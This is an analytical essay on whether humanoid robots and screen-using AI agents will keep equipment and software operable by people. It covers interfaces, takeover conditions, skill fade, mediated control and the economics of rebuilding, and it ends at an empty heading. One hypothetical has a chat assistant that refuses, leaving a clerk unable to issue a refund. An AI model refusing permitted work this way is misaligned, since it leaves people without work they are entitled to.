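# Whether humanoid robots and computer-using agents will keep the world operable by people

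## The claim and the machines it concerns

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape and reach of a person. A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates software as a person does, by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Because both fit into surroundings that people made for themselves, some expect them to take over much physical and office work. Some also find this reassuring for the long run, reasoning that if machines use the doors, tools, cockpits and screens that already exist, those things will stay in place and people could always take over again. The world would then remain human-operable, meaning that people could run it at a useful level of output with the controls, information, time, authority, skill and staff that they have or could get soon enough.

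A humanoid robot in a refinery could grip and turn the wheel of a hand-operated valve on a cooling line without anyone altering the valve. If the robot broke down overnight, a worker could turn the same wheel in the morning. This example is hypothetical, but companies are preparing to use robots at such sites. The Chinese robot maker Unitree is forming a joint venture with an arm of the state oil company CNPC to develop robots for inspection and emergency response at oil, gas and refining sites, according to Global Times' *Unitree ties up with oil giant, AI startup* (2026).

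The office counterpart is an agent that fills in a web form. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that books a meeting in Google Calendar. It opens the ordinary web page, navigates it by sight, fills in the fields and clicks the buttons. Its owner could book the next meeting on the same page.

The think tank RethinkX argues in *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026) that factory floors, staircases, vehicles, tools and control panels are all designed for the human body, so a humanoid can use them as they are, while a specialized robot usually needs its owner to adapt the surroundings. RethinkX adds that a humanoid can learn from recordings of people at work, that a software update can move it from one trade to another, and that people find its shape familiar. But it expects these advantages to dominate for only roughly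 a decade, and it allows that specialized designs may make sense again once robots are plentiful and AI is mature. RethinkX is also forecasting which robots will sell. It does not go on to infer that people could later take the work back, and instead likens human workers to the horses that the automobile displaced.

Some machines already at work have no place for a person. The Swedish company Einride makes electric trucks without cabs, so nobody can climb in and drive one if its automation fails. In September 2026 two of these trucks began hauling freight between a logistics company's sites in Marysville, Ohio, partly on public roads. A remote operator watches each truck and can intervene (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio*, 2026). Salisbury (2026), in *Lidl and Einride put Germany’s first cab-less electric truck on public roads*,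 describes another that supplies a Lidl supermarket near Kassel under a federal permit.

Software can also lack controls for people, as a vehicle without a cab does. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026. According to the German broadcaster DW, agents post by sending commands from their own programs to the site's, without using a button that a person could see and press. People may read the posts, and some also appear to have posted by posing as AI, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. An interface that only programs can call therefore doesn't entirely shut people out, but a person needs a program and some technical skill to do what a button would let anyone do.

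Drop-in automation puts a machine or agent in a person's place and changes nothing else. Redesign changes the surroundings, equipment or workflow to suit the machine, whether or not people can still use the result. The conclusion that the world will stay operable by people depends on drop-in automation prevailing, or at least on redesign keeping the controls that people need.

### Robots with and without a human shape

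A humanoid's selling point is that one body can do many jobs. NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026) compares Apollo, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik, with a self-driving tugger train. The train pulls boxes through a warehouse but cannot load or unload itself. Apollo can take the boxes off a shelf, walk them to a pallet and then switch to another task.

Commercial plans for such robots are large and conditional. Apptronik and the logistics company GXO aim to put up to 1,000 Apollos in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Speed remains a weak point. UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, said in January 2026 that its latest humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker. The figure is eleven months old, but UBTech sells the robots and had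 reason to overstate their efficiency. *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the company's partnerships with large technology firms as pilots and concept tests so far.

The humanoid robots considered here do not need legs. The HMND 01 Alpha, from a British startup, has a humanlike upper body with two arms on a wheeled base. In a two-week trial at a Siemens electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany, it picked crates from storage stacks, carried them to conveyor belts and set them down where human workers would collect them. The Next Web (2026) stressed that this happened in live production, next to people and other machines, where a failure would have had consequences. Siemens calls the robot a humanoid despite its wheels, though the label matters little to the question of who could take over the work. A wheeled robot with arms needs a flat floor, but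 it can use existing shelves, crates and belts without modification.

Purpose-built machines are much older and far more common. Each does one task or a few related ones, often in surroundings made for it. The typical industrial robot repeats the same motion in a space laid out around it, and most factory automation still works this way, according to Siemens' *Industry Signals*. Even RethinkX concedes that a fixed arm welds car frames better than any human-shaped machine could, and that a wheeled cart moves boxes more efficiently than legs do.

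A cabless truck is also purpose-built, and leaving out the person can be part of its appeal. Glucker reports in *The Future Of Trucking Might Not Even Have A Driver's Cab* that Humble Robotics promises its new electric hauler will weigh 20 percent less than a traditional semi-truck because it doesn't need to accommodate anyone. The company intends it for short trips around railyards, seaports and large warehouses.

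In *Are humanoid robots creepy?*, an article for the consultancy Oxford Economics, Cone and McLoughlin (2025) expect machines that can cope with existing homes and workplaces to be extremely valuable. But they doubt that such machines must look like people, and they note that new factories designed for automation could limit demand for humanoids.

### Agents and the interfaces they use

Most people use software through its graphical interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and forms on the screen. A computer-using agent works through the same interface. It takes a screenshot and passes it to an AI model, which interprets the screen and chooses an action, such as clicking on a certain spot or typing a date. The agent performs the action, takes another screenshot to see the result, and repeats the process until the task is done. Some agents also read the accessibility tree, a text outline of the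 buttons and fields on the screen.

Errors can build up over a long loop. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time and never notices its slips would finish a twenty-step job correctly only about two times in three. In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues judged screen-using agents less ready for production than agents that call other programs directly, citing compounding errors of this kind and the trouble caused by changes in page layout. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the reliability gap may well have narrowed, but screen-using agents still need the extra steps.

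An application programming interface, or API, is a set of structured commands that lets one program call another without using the screen. An agent with the right address and login can book the calendar meeting in a single call containing the date and time. That is faster and cheaper than a series of clicks, but the agent can do only what the developers chose to expose, while an agent using the screen can try anything visible. Calls also happen out of sight. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person can watch each click of a screen-using agent and step in partway.

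A GUI and an API are often two layers of the same product. In 2011, engineers at Heroku, a company that hosts web applications, set out to make their public API powerful enough to run the company's own dashboard without any private commands. One of them recalls in *The Second Wave of the API-first Economy* that this worked, and that a developer the team had never met used the same API to build Heroku's first iPhone app. When an API is that complete and open, people who lose a GUI can build another one.

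The command line, or CLI, is a text-based interface in which the user types a command and the program prints a result. People can work this way, and programmers do so daily, but they have to know the commands. Text also suits AI models. In *Maybe We Should Stop Investing in GUI-Centric Software Companies*, Zhong (2026) lists Google Workspace, Salesforce and Atlassian among the firms that announced command lines or official connections for agents in early 2026, and describes them as bypassing the screens they had spent billions on. Zhong is a venture investor arguing for a thesis, and a company can add a command line and still keep its screens.

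Many of those new connections use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common standard for linking AI systems to tools and data. The maker of an application writes an MCP server, a program that offers the application's functions in a standard form, and the maker of an AI assistant writes a client that can connect to any such server. Linking five assistants to ten applications then takes fifteen pieces of software instead of fifty custom links. *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes MCP as an interface for AI that is parallel to the web interfaces people use.

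Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation has hosted it since December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of its developer kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million in the same month a year earlier. Downloads measure the activity of developers and their automated systems more than work done by agents, but use by agents has also grown. ChatGPT users' agents called tools through MCP 98 times as often in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), which does not give the January figure. MCP is also used beyond office software. One MCP server lets an agent direct robot dogs and industrial machines in plain language, with no change to the robots' own code.

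A few services offer agent-native interfaces, which are designed for AI agents rather than for people or human programmers. Parallel (2025), for example, sells a web search built for AI from the start. It returns compact text for a model to read, instead of the ranked links that an ordinary search engine gives a person to click.

### Why the question matters

Handing work to AI is easier to undo while people can still run the equipment. A warehouse owner who regrets switching to robots but has kept the old shelves and screens can hire workers to use them within weeks, if workers are available. An owner who has rebuilt the warehouse for machines must first convert it back. The same holds on a much larger scale. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider how growing dependence on AI could erode people's influence over the course of civilization. They stress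 that delegation alone does not make this loss permanent, because people may keep the right to decide, institutions that can revise the arrangement, and options for replacing the AI. Equipment that people can still operate is one option for replacing the AI, but it is of little use without the right to decide and institutions that can act on it.

Discussions of the subject often merge three questions: whether interfaces for people will survive, whether machines will use them, and whether people could use them to take over from machines. The answers can differ for the same product. Blender, a 3D graphics program, now has an official MCP server, so an agent can inspect a scene without using the graphical interface. That interface exists because artists want it. If artists stopped using Blender, agents that bypass the interface would give Blender's makers no reason to maintain it.

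A machine's use of human equipment does not guarantee that people could replace the machine. If humanoids staffed a chain of warehouses for fifteen years, people could still use every shelf and scanner, and a visitor could pick any single order. But running the whole chain would take thousands of people who know the work, and they might by then have moved to other trades.

The Ohio trucks raise the opposite possibility, since they have no cab but a person has some means of controlling them from a distance. How useful this is depends on what "intervene" involves. The operator might steer the truck over a data link, or might only approve a maneuver that the truck's software then plans and performs. If the software failed, an operator who steers could still bring the truck in, provided that the link and the actuators worked, but one who only approves maneuvers could not.

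## What it takes for people to be able to operate something

An operator who can steer a truck from a distance may still be unable to run it for a working day. The video might lag, the owner might reserve the steering function for its engineers, or the same operator might have thirty other trucks to look after. Working controls are only part of what people need. To operate something, they need:

- physical access to it, with controls that work
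- information about its state in a form they can read
- a pace they can keep up with
- authority, meaning legal permission as well as keys, passwords and software permissions
- the skill to do the work
- enough staff to do all of it for as long as necessary

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a related list of what people need to supervise high-risk AI: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. But a supervisor's purpose is to reduce risk, which one alert person with a stop button can sometimes do. Running a plant also takes many people working many hours. Even for stopping a robot, an emergency button or takeover interface gives little protection to an operator who lacks information, training, physical access or time, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied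 Intelligence* (2026).

### Losing one condition at a time

A hypothetical waterworks cleans river water for a town. Automation runs it, but people could take over. The valves have handwheels, the gauges are easy to read, and the water takes hours to pass through the tanks. The shift manager holds the keys and passwords, and forty trained workers live nearby. Any one of the changes below would alone stop them from running the plant.

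If the owner replaces the handwheels with sealed valves that accept only digital commands, the workers know what to do but have no way to do it. If the owner keeps the handwheels but replaces the gauges with a data stream that only the control software can decode, the workers can open a valve but can't tell how much chlorine is in the water.

A treatment process could also become too fast for them to operate. If the chemical dose had to change several times a second, a worker would always be late, even with a clear display and a working dial. Researchers who study automated cars compare takeover time, the time a driver needs to resume control, with the time budget, the time the situation allows. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, relates the outcome of a takeover to both.

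People can lack the authority to operate something because they don't have legal permission or software access. A regulator might license only automated operation, or the only administrator password might belong to a supplier that has gone out of business.

The workers may also lack the skills or the numbers to run the plant. If all forty had only ever watched the automation, they would have the keys and the readings but might not know how to clear a clogged filter. If thirty-five skilled workers moved away, the remaining five would know how to do every job in the plant but would be too few to do them all at once. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, so eight such posts need at least 34 people.

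In March 2019, ransomware locked files on thousands of computers at the Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro, which quickly had to find enough people who could work without them. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, describes staff working with pen and paper while some plants switched to manual procedures. Retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back. Briggs was writing for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery and had reason to present it favorably. Even so, the account shows that the company's equipment still allowed manual work, but that some of the necessary knowledge came from people it no longer employed.

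### Skill that fades without use

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that people no longer practice, because the automation does the work.

Bainbridge's main examples come from industrial plants. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a process instead of controlling it may now perform like a beginner. They also struggle to tell whether a gauge is swinging because of a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. And people tend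 to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Knowledge of how a plant behaves also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom lessons without practice could replace experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manually run plants would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, whereas someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm starts without that knowledge. Constant monitoring isn't a realistic substitute, since even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

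Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The most successful automation may need the most investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

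In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to encourage pilots to fly manually, because safe flight depends on pilots maintaining that skill (Werfelman, 2017). In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that people who approve an agent's work instead of doing it themselves lose the skills they need to review it well, though they describe the evidence about agents as still emerging.

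Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on earlier studies, and it does not measure how fast people lose or regain skills. She also thought people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to takeovers that have to succeed within seconds or minutes. If the town had a week of stored water, rusty workers could make some mistakes and relearn the job.

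### How much output is enough

People can often run something partially. After the attack on Norsk Hydro, the company switched its potlines, which process molten aluminum and have to run around the clock, to manual mode (Claims Journal, 2019). Claims Journal reported about two weeks later that output had fallen by half in the business that makes components for carmakers and builders, while most other units carried on with workarounds. Hydro described production in those other units as close to normal but dependent on labor-intensive manual procedures. Output alone would therefore have overstated how well the company could manage without its computers, because its staff might not have been able to keep up that effort for years.

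Suppose people can run the imaginary waterworks at 15 percent of its normal output. It normally produces 20 million liters a day for 50,000 residents, or 400 liters each, including what businesses use and what leaks from the pipes. By hand it produces 3 million liters, or 60 liters each. If 50 liters a day is enough for a resident's drinking, cooking and basic washing, the town can just get by.

Leaks could spoil this result. Suppose 40 of the original 400 liters escape from the pipes. Leakage depends more on water pressure than on how much water people use, so at normal pressure the town would still lose about 40 liters per resident, leaving only 20. It would have to lower the pressure or deliver water by tanker.

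Stored water gives a town more time to repair its plant. If a full reservoir holds 20 million liters and the town halves its normal use, the level falls by 7 million liters a day and the reservoir lasts almost three days. Manual operation at 15 percent of normal output is then enough for a two-day repair, but for a two-month repair the town would have to cut its use much further, find another source or train workers who can raise output. This low output would matter less if nine other plants also supplied the town. Whether people can operate a plant therefore depends on how much they could produce, how soon and for how long, compared with what others need from it.

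For some machines, the quality of control is a better measure than output, since an aircraft, for example, cannot fly at 15 percent of its normal speed. NASA requires that crews be able to fly their spacecraft by hand with handling at the best of three levels, which are based on test pilots' ratings on a ten-point scale. Operability can also vary between tasks on one machine. The FAA treats specific tasks as automated, rather than the whole aircraft, and sets requirements accordingly. Workers at the waterworks might be able to run the pumps by hand but not the chemical dosing.

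### Surviving, watching and switching off

People can survive in a place without being able to operate it. NASA's standard for spacecraft that carry people sets separate requirements for a safe environment and for control by the crew. It also defines a passenger as someone on board with no responsibility for any mission task. Riders in a driverless bus may likewise be comfortable but have no way to drive it. With remote controls, people can also sometimes operate equipment in places where they could not survive.

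To operate something, people must also be able to change what it does, not just watch it. A wall of screens might show every pump at the waterworks but offer no way to adjust one. Sterz and colleagues point out that a mere observer can only watch a risk turn into harm, and that a person with a broken stop button is in the same position.

A stop button lets people halt a machine but not do its job. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops an AI agent, from takeover, which lets the user take control of the task. Even interruption can be awkward if the agent is halfway through a transaction. Shutting down a waterworks would end any danger from faulty dosing, but it would leave the town with no new supply of clean water.

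Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access to shut down an AI system and still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, adds that removing an AI system does not restore the human capacity it displaced. Frimpong's case studies provide stronger evidence of lasting harm from a Dutch benefits algorithm than of lost skills, but the general point follows from Bainbridge's argument.

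Some off switches return a machine to human control. A US aviation rule, 14 C.F.R. § 25.1329, requires both pilots' control wheels in an airliner to have a quick way to disengage the autopilot. A pilot who presses the button already has a hand on the wheel and knows how to fly. In an aircraft with no controls for a pilot, the same button would leave nobody flying.

### Direct and mediated control

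A person has direct control of equipment when their commands reach it without depending on the automation's judgment. Control is mediated when the person states a goal and the automation decides how, or whether, to carry it out. Direct control can still pass through computers. For example, a drive-by-wire system converts the steering wheel's movement into an electrical signal but does not decide whether to turn.

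NASA requires that crews be able to control a spacecraft's flight path and attitude by hand, except during part of the ascent through the atmosphere. Crews must also be able to override higher-level software, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. Manual control can still use simpler software to turn the movement of a stick into thruster firings.

NASA and SpaceX disagree over whether the company's Starship lunar lander meets the manual control requirement, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). In March 2026, NASA's inspector general warned that automation might become the only way to land if no solution was found before the critical design review. NASA had already waived the requirement for SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, but by then the company had years of experience with a cargo version.

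A tablet on which a passenger sets a destination gives mediated control. The passenger chooses the destination, while the car's software chooses the route, steers, brakes and may prevent the car from leaving. In everyday speech, the passenger may well be "using" or even "operating" the car. US vehicle safety rules, as reproduced by J. J. Keller, define a driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control, which excludes a passenger with a tablet, but that definition is meant only for safety standards. If the purpose is to let people take over from machines, the tablet doesn't make the car human-operable, because it is no longer useful when the driving software fails. A joystick on the same tablet could make the car human-operable if its signals reached the steering and brakes without depending on that software.

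Mediated control still has considerable value. It lets more people use the car on an ordinary day, because someone who has never learned to drive can set a destination. It also lets people remain in charge of things they do not run themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a delivery company that controls whether packages arrive on time while its drivers do the driving. On this account, being in control cannot mean actively controlling every component.

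Another common standard is "meaningful human control." *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) explains that this standard requires an automated system's behavior to follow the reasons of the relevant people, and responsibility for that behavior to be traceable to at least one person. An automated truck could meet both requirements without a steering wheel, pedals or other manual controls. People would have some control over the truck while its automation worked, but they could not take over the driving.

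### Hard cases

A remote driver with a steering wheel, pedals and live video can operate a cabless truck if the driving software cannot override or alter the driver's commands and the video arrives quickly enough. For manual piloting of spacecraft, NASA allows a display delay of at most 50 milliseconds. A truck at 80 kilometers an hour travels about 1.1 meters in that time, and almost 7 meters in 0.3 seconds. NASA's limit does not apply to trucks, and a slow vehicle in a fenced yard could tolerate a longer delay.

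There must also be enough people to take over. If one remote driver covers ten trucks and the automation fails in all of them, the company can keep only one moving and has to park the rest. The handover must be clear too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording who or what has control and whether the recipient has taken over, since otherwise each side may expect the other to act.

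When the data link goes down, the same truck is no longer human-operable. The remote driver still has the skill, the authority and a wheel, but the wheel no longer controls the truck. A mechanic with a handheld controller that plugs into the truck could restore direct control. Otherwise, people have to wait for the link to return or tow the truck. An hour's wait may be harmless for a load of gravel, but a network failure that strands every truck in a region is much more serious.

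An intact control room isn't enough if its staff retired ten years ago. The switches work, the displays are clear and the owner has every password, but nobody on the payroll has run the plant, so it isn't human-operable today. It might become so in several months if some of the retirees can teach, the manuals match the equipment and the plant can run slowly while newcomers practice. That would be of little help if the plant had to restart within a day. The owner would have been better prepared if a small crew had run the plant by hand for a few days each year.

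Software that has no screen of its own but comes with a chat assistant resembles the car with the tablet. A clerk types "refund this customer," and the assistant chooses and sends the commands, which the clerk doesn't see. If the assistant breaks or refuses, the clerk can't issue the refund. A programmer with the documentation and the right credentials could still send the commands directly, so a few specialists can operate the software. One specialist may be enough for twenty refunds a day, but for twenty thousand the company would need a new interface for the clerks.

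Finally, people need enough time to check what agents do, even on a working screen they know how to use. If agents make 3,000 changes an hour on an ordering screen and each change takes 30 seconds to check, one person can check 120 an hour, or 4 percent, and checking them all would take 25 people. Bainbridge concluded that an operator cannot verify in real time that a faster computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable overall. Asking staff to approve each change would not solve this. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue," in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

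Staff who cannot keep up with the agents might still be able to replace them. Suppose the staff can stop all the agents at once, and ten employees can each make one change a minute. Together they would make 600 changes an hour, a fifth of the agents' 3,000. That could be enough if most of the agents' changes were small price adjustments that nobody needs, but if each one was a customer's order, the backlog would grow by 2,400 orders an hour.

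## Why machines may be made to fit the human world, and when rebuilding pays

The ten employees could step in for the agents because the ordering screen was still there. The expectation that screens, handles and cabs will still exist in a few decades rests on an argument about cost:

1. Most existing equipment suits the human body and senses.
2. Fitting a machine to this equipment costs less than rebuilding the equipment to suit a machine.
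3. That will remain true for a long time.
4. So interfaces for people will survive.

Advocates and critics of humanoids agree that most equipment suits people. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks humanoids are a poor fit for advanced manufacturing, but he writes in *Toward deep automation* that today's factories are designed for humans. He adds that simple machines already make most of the movements in these factories.

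People disagree about whether fitting a machine to human equipment is cheaper than rebuilding. RethinkX says it is. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) agree, and expect general-purpose robots to work in human-built spaces "without extensive retrofitting." Drexler and some makers of specialized robots disagree when the work is repetitive and high-volume.

Hardly anyone argues that this will last. Even RethinkX expects humanoids to dominate for only about a decade, and other forecasters who expect humanoids to come first also expect something else to follow. Anyone who argues that interfaces for people will survive therefore needs to explain why they would remain once they are no longer the cheapest choice.

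### What a human shape saves

RethinkX claims four advantages for the human shape, but only its fit with existing surroundings bears directly on whether controls for people survive. Humanoids are also cheaper to develop because they are easier to train on data from people at work, but that advantage should shrink as other robots record their own work. The third advantage, changing jobs through a software update, applies to any adaptable robot, whatever its shape. People's familiarity with the human shape matters only where people are present, so it gives the owner of an empty factory no reason to keep controls for people. RethinkX itself expects dog-shaped guard robots and mule-shaped carriers to arrive soon after humanoids.

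### Whether robots would keep human-sized tools on sale

Large numbers of humanoids might give manufacturers a reason to keep making equipment that people can use. Suppose a construction company owns 200 robots with five-fingered hands. When its drills wear out, it will replace them with ones that fit those hands, whether or not it still employs any builders. Drill makers can then sell the same product for people and robots, and the next robot maker will copy the human hand because so many tools already fit it.

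Liu and colleagues come close to this idea, though they don't discuss the incentives of tool makers. They want engineers to specify the needs of people and humanoids separately, then design places that suit both. They propose this as good design, but owners might not pay for it.

One weakness of this standards argument is that a robot doesn't need everything a person needs from a tool. A drill must have a handle that fits the robot's hand, but the robot could start it by radio, so the maker could leave out the trigger. A humanoid could also turn a valve in the dark and learn the valve's position over a data link, so the owner could remove the lamp and the gauge. A plant might keep its human dimensions and still lose the light, ventilation, labels and displays that workers rely on. The kind of humanoid also matters, because Liu and colleagues sort humanoids into four classes and only the two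 with legs can climb stairs. If wheeled models outsell legged ones, new buildings will need doors and shelves of ordinary size but perhaps no ladders.

A large fleet can also create its own standard. Once a million robots share the same wrist connector, toolmakers have a big enough market to justify a separate product that snaps onto the wrist and needs no handle. The standards argument is therefore most convincing for hospitals, homes and building sites, where people are likely to remain among the users and customers, and much less convincing for a warehouse with a thousand identical robots and no staff.

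### Humanoids as a stage on the way

In *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, accepts that humanoids can replace workers one for one without much retrofitting. But it calls them "transition labor" and compares them to the electric motors that factory owners first installed in place of steam engines without changing the factory layout.

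FAI expects larger gains from industrial robots equipped with AI. Factories now usually have to deliver every part to an industrial robot in the same place and at the same angle, and installation and setup cost more than the robot. A robot arm that could see the part and adjust its grip would need less preparation. It might also take on jobs that vary too much for a fixed program, such as sewing limp fabric or grinding castings that differ slightly. RethinkX considers it a drawback of specialized robots that adapting their surroundings is slow and expensive, but FAI thinks AI will reduce this cost.

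Keeping people near robots is also expensive. Under US safety guidance, as FAI summarizes it, industrial robots should stand behind guardrails, slow down around workers and be powered off during maintenance. An owner with no workers on the floor could remove the guardrails and run the robots at full speed.

These savings may arrive late and all at once, because even one remaining electrician needs light, a safe path and a toilet. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026) points out that a factory with 70 percent of its tasks automated still needs break rooms, parking, comfortable air and safety procedures for the people who do the rest. It estimates that an owner can do without such facilities only when robots can handle somewhere between 90 and 98 percent of the manual tasks, weighted by economic value. Fang, Tao and Li are affiliated with a robotics company,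 and they provide no factory data to support this range.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar describe the move away from human equipment as part of a much faster scenario. AI first directs human workers, then robots that can build more robots. Many early robots may be humanoids because most equipment suits human workers, but Davidson and Hadshar expect "large efficiency gains" from eventually dropping that constraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same forecast, though neither paper estimates the size of the gains.

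Forethought tentatively expects that once machines can do all physical labor, the number of robots and similar machines will initially take between one and a few years to double. If other equipment grew at the same pace and doubled every two years, the equipment that existed at the start would make up only an eighth of the total after six years. Human-compatible equipment could then become a small part of the economy even if nobody scrapped or rebuilt any of it.

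### A thousandfold advantage and its conditions

Drexler goes further than Davidson and Hadshar and puts a figure on the gain. He imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A general-purpose robot would perform them one after another, while a production line would use 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion as the products flow past. With every device busy, the line finishes one product in the time of one motion, which is also the average rate of 1,000 robots working side by side. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, as Drexler supposes, the line produces 100 × 10 = 1,000 times as much per dollar of machinery.

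The line costs a thousandth as much as robots only if customers want everything it can make. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and takes one second per motion, while a device costs $1,000 and takes a tenth of a second. The line's 1,000 devices cost $1 million and, running nonstop, make about 315 million products a year. Each robot makes about 31,500. If customers want only one million a year, 32 robots can supply them for $3.2 million, about three times the cost of the line. If customers want fewer than about 280,000, nine robots are enough, and they cost $900,000, less than the line.

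The calculation also leaves out the cost of designing the line. If design and setup add $9 million, the line costs as much as 100 robots, and the owner has to sell about 3.2 million products a year for it to break even with them. The break-even volume rises further if the product changes every year and each change requires a new line, while the robots last five years and need only new instructions. Over those five years the owner pays $50 million for five lines and has to sell almost 16 million products a year to break even.

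Drexler acknowledges that he is describing motions that machines repeat millions of times, in surroundings that engineers can design together with the machines. He grants that humanoids may have a role where work calls for legs and improvisation. He also expects AI to take over much of the design work, which would reduce the $9 million in the example. FAI describes plants today where FANUC builds robots and Xiaomi assembles phones with minimal human supervision, but people still have to reprogram the machines whenever the process changes.

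Small-batch production wouldn't necessarily preserve a place for people either. Fang and colleagues calculate the smallest worthwhile production run by dividing the setup cost by what each unit earns above its variable cost. If setup costs $200,000 and each unit earns $20, the factory has to make at least 10,000 units. If adaptable robots cut the setup cost to $2,000, a run of 100 is enough. That weakens Drexler's case for fixed production lines, but Fang and colleagues expect factories that use such robots to do without human workers and facilities for them.

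The price of robots also matters. Drexler cites a single robotic hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, and Moulin (2025), in *Beyond the humanoid hype*, put a whole humanoid at $50,000 to $250,000. If a robot's price fell to $10,000 while the simple device still cost $1,000, the line's advantage at full volume would drop from 1,000-fold to 100-fold.

Moulin, who runs Exotec, a maker of specialized warehouse robots, asks whether anyone would rather have a humanoid wash the dishes than a $1,000 dishwasher. The dishwasher is certainly the better buy, and anyone can load it, press its buttons, and use the sink when it breaks. A purpose-built machine can be far more efficient than a humanoid and still be usable by people, so rejecting humanoids doesn't necessarily mean giving up controls for people. Those controls are at risk when leaving them out saves money.

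### When rebuilding pays

Let S be the yearly saving from a machine-only layout, compared with robots working in a layout that people could also use. Let K be the extra cost of the machine-only layout, including any output lost during construction. The owner could earn a yearly return r by investing the money elsewhere, so a dollar saved a year from now is worth only 1/(1+r) dollars today. If the saving lasts L years, its present value V is:

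V = S/(1+r) + S/(1+r)^2 + … + S/(1+r)^L

Multiplying both sides by 1+r brings every saving forward by a year. The right-hand side gains S at the beginning and loses S/(1+r)^L at the end, so rV = S − S/(1+r)^L, and therefore:

V = S × (1 − (1+r)^−L) / r

Rebuilding pays when V is greater than K.

In an illustrative warehouse, a machine-only layout would save $2 million a year for 15 years. With r at 8 percent, V is about $17.1 million. If converting a working site costs $20 million, the owner would lose almost $3 million and should keep the existing layout. At a new site, the owner has to pay for floors, shelves and machines anyway, so a machine-only layout might add only $3 million to the cost and gain the owner about $14 million. The owner would therefore keep the old warehouse usable by people but build the new one for machines only, even though the technology and yearly saving are the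 same.

The result for the old site could easily change. Conversion would pay if the saving rose to $2.4 million a year, if it lasted 21 years, or if the owner's required return fell to 5 percent. It would also pay if AI, which FAI expects to reduce setup costs, brought the cost of conversion down to $15 million. The new site leaves much more room for error, since a saving of just over $350,000 a year would cover the extra $3 million.

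Cheaper humanoids weaken the case for rebuilding because they reduce the savings. Suppose the human-compatible warehouse costs $5 million a year to run, including $3 million for robot labor, and the machine-only warehouse costs $3 million. If the price of robot labor halves, the saving drops from $2 million to $500,000 a year. Its present value is then $4.3 million, only slightly more than the extra cost at the new site. RethinkX's *15 Insights into Humanoid Robotics* forecasts a much steeper fall, from just under $10 an hour when humanoids enter the market to under $1 before 2035. If robot labor fell to a tenth of its original price, the human-compatible warehouse would be cheaper to run than the machine-only one.

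That example holds the cost of purpose-built machines constant, but that cost is unlikely to stay the same. FAI points out that humanoid arms and industrial robots use many of the same components, so cheaper parts would lower the cost of both. How long fitting machines to human surroundings remains cheaper depends on how fast the cost of general-purpose robots falls compared with the cost of designing and installing specialized equipment.

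Specialized robots can already pass the break-even test if their makers' promises hold. Most of these companies promise payback in about five years, according to Moulin. A machine that pays for itself in five years saves a fifth of its price each year. Over 15 years, at a discount rate of 8 percent, those savings are worth about 1.7 times its price. But the promised savings are presumably measured against the cost of today's workers, and they would be smaller if the alternative were a cheap, capable humanoid.

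### What the owner leaves out

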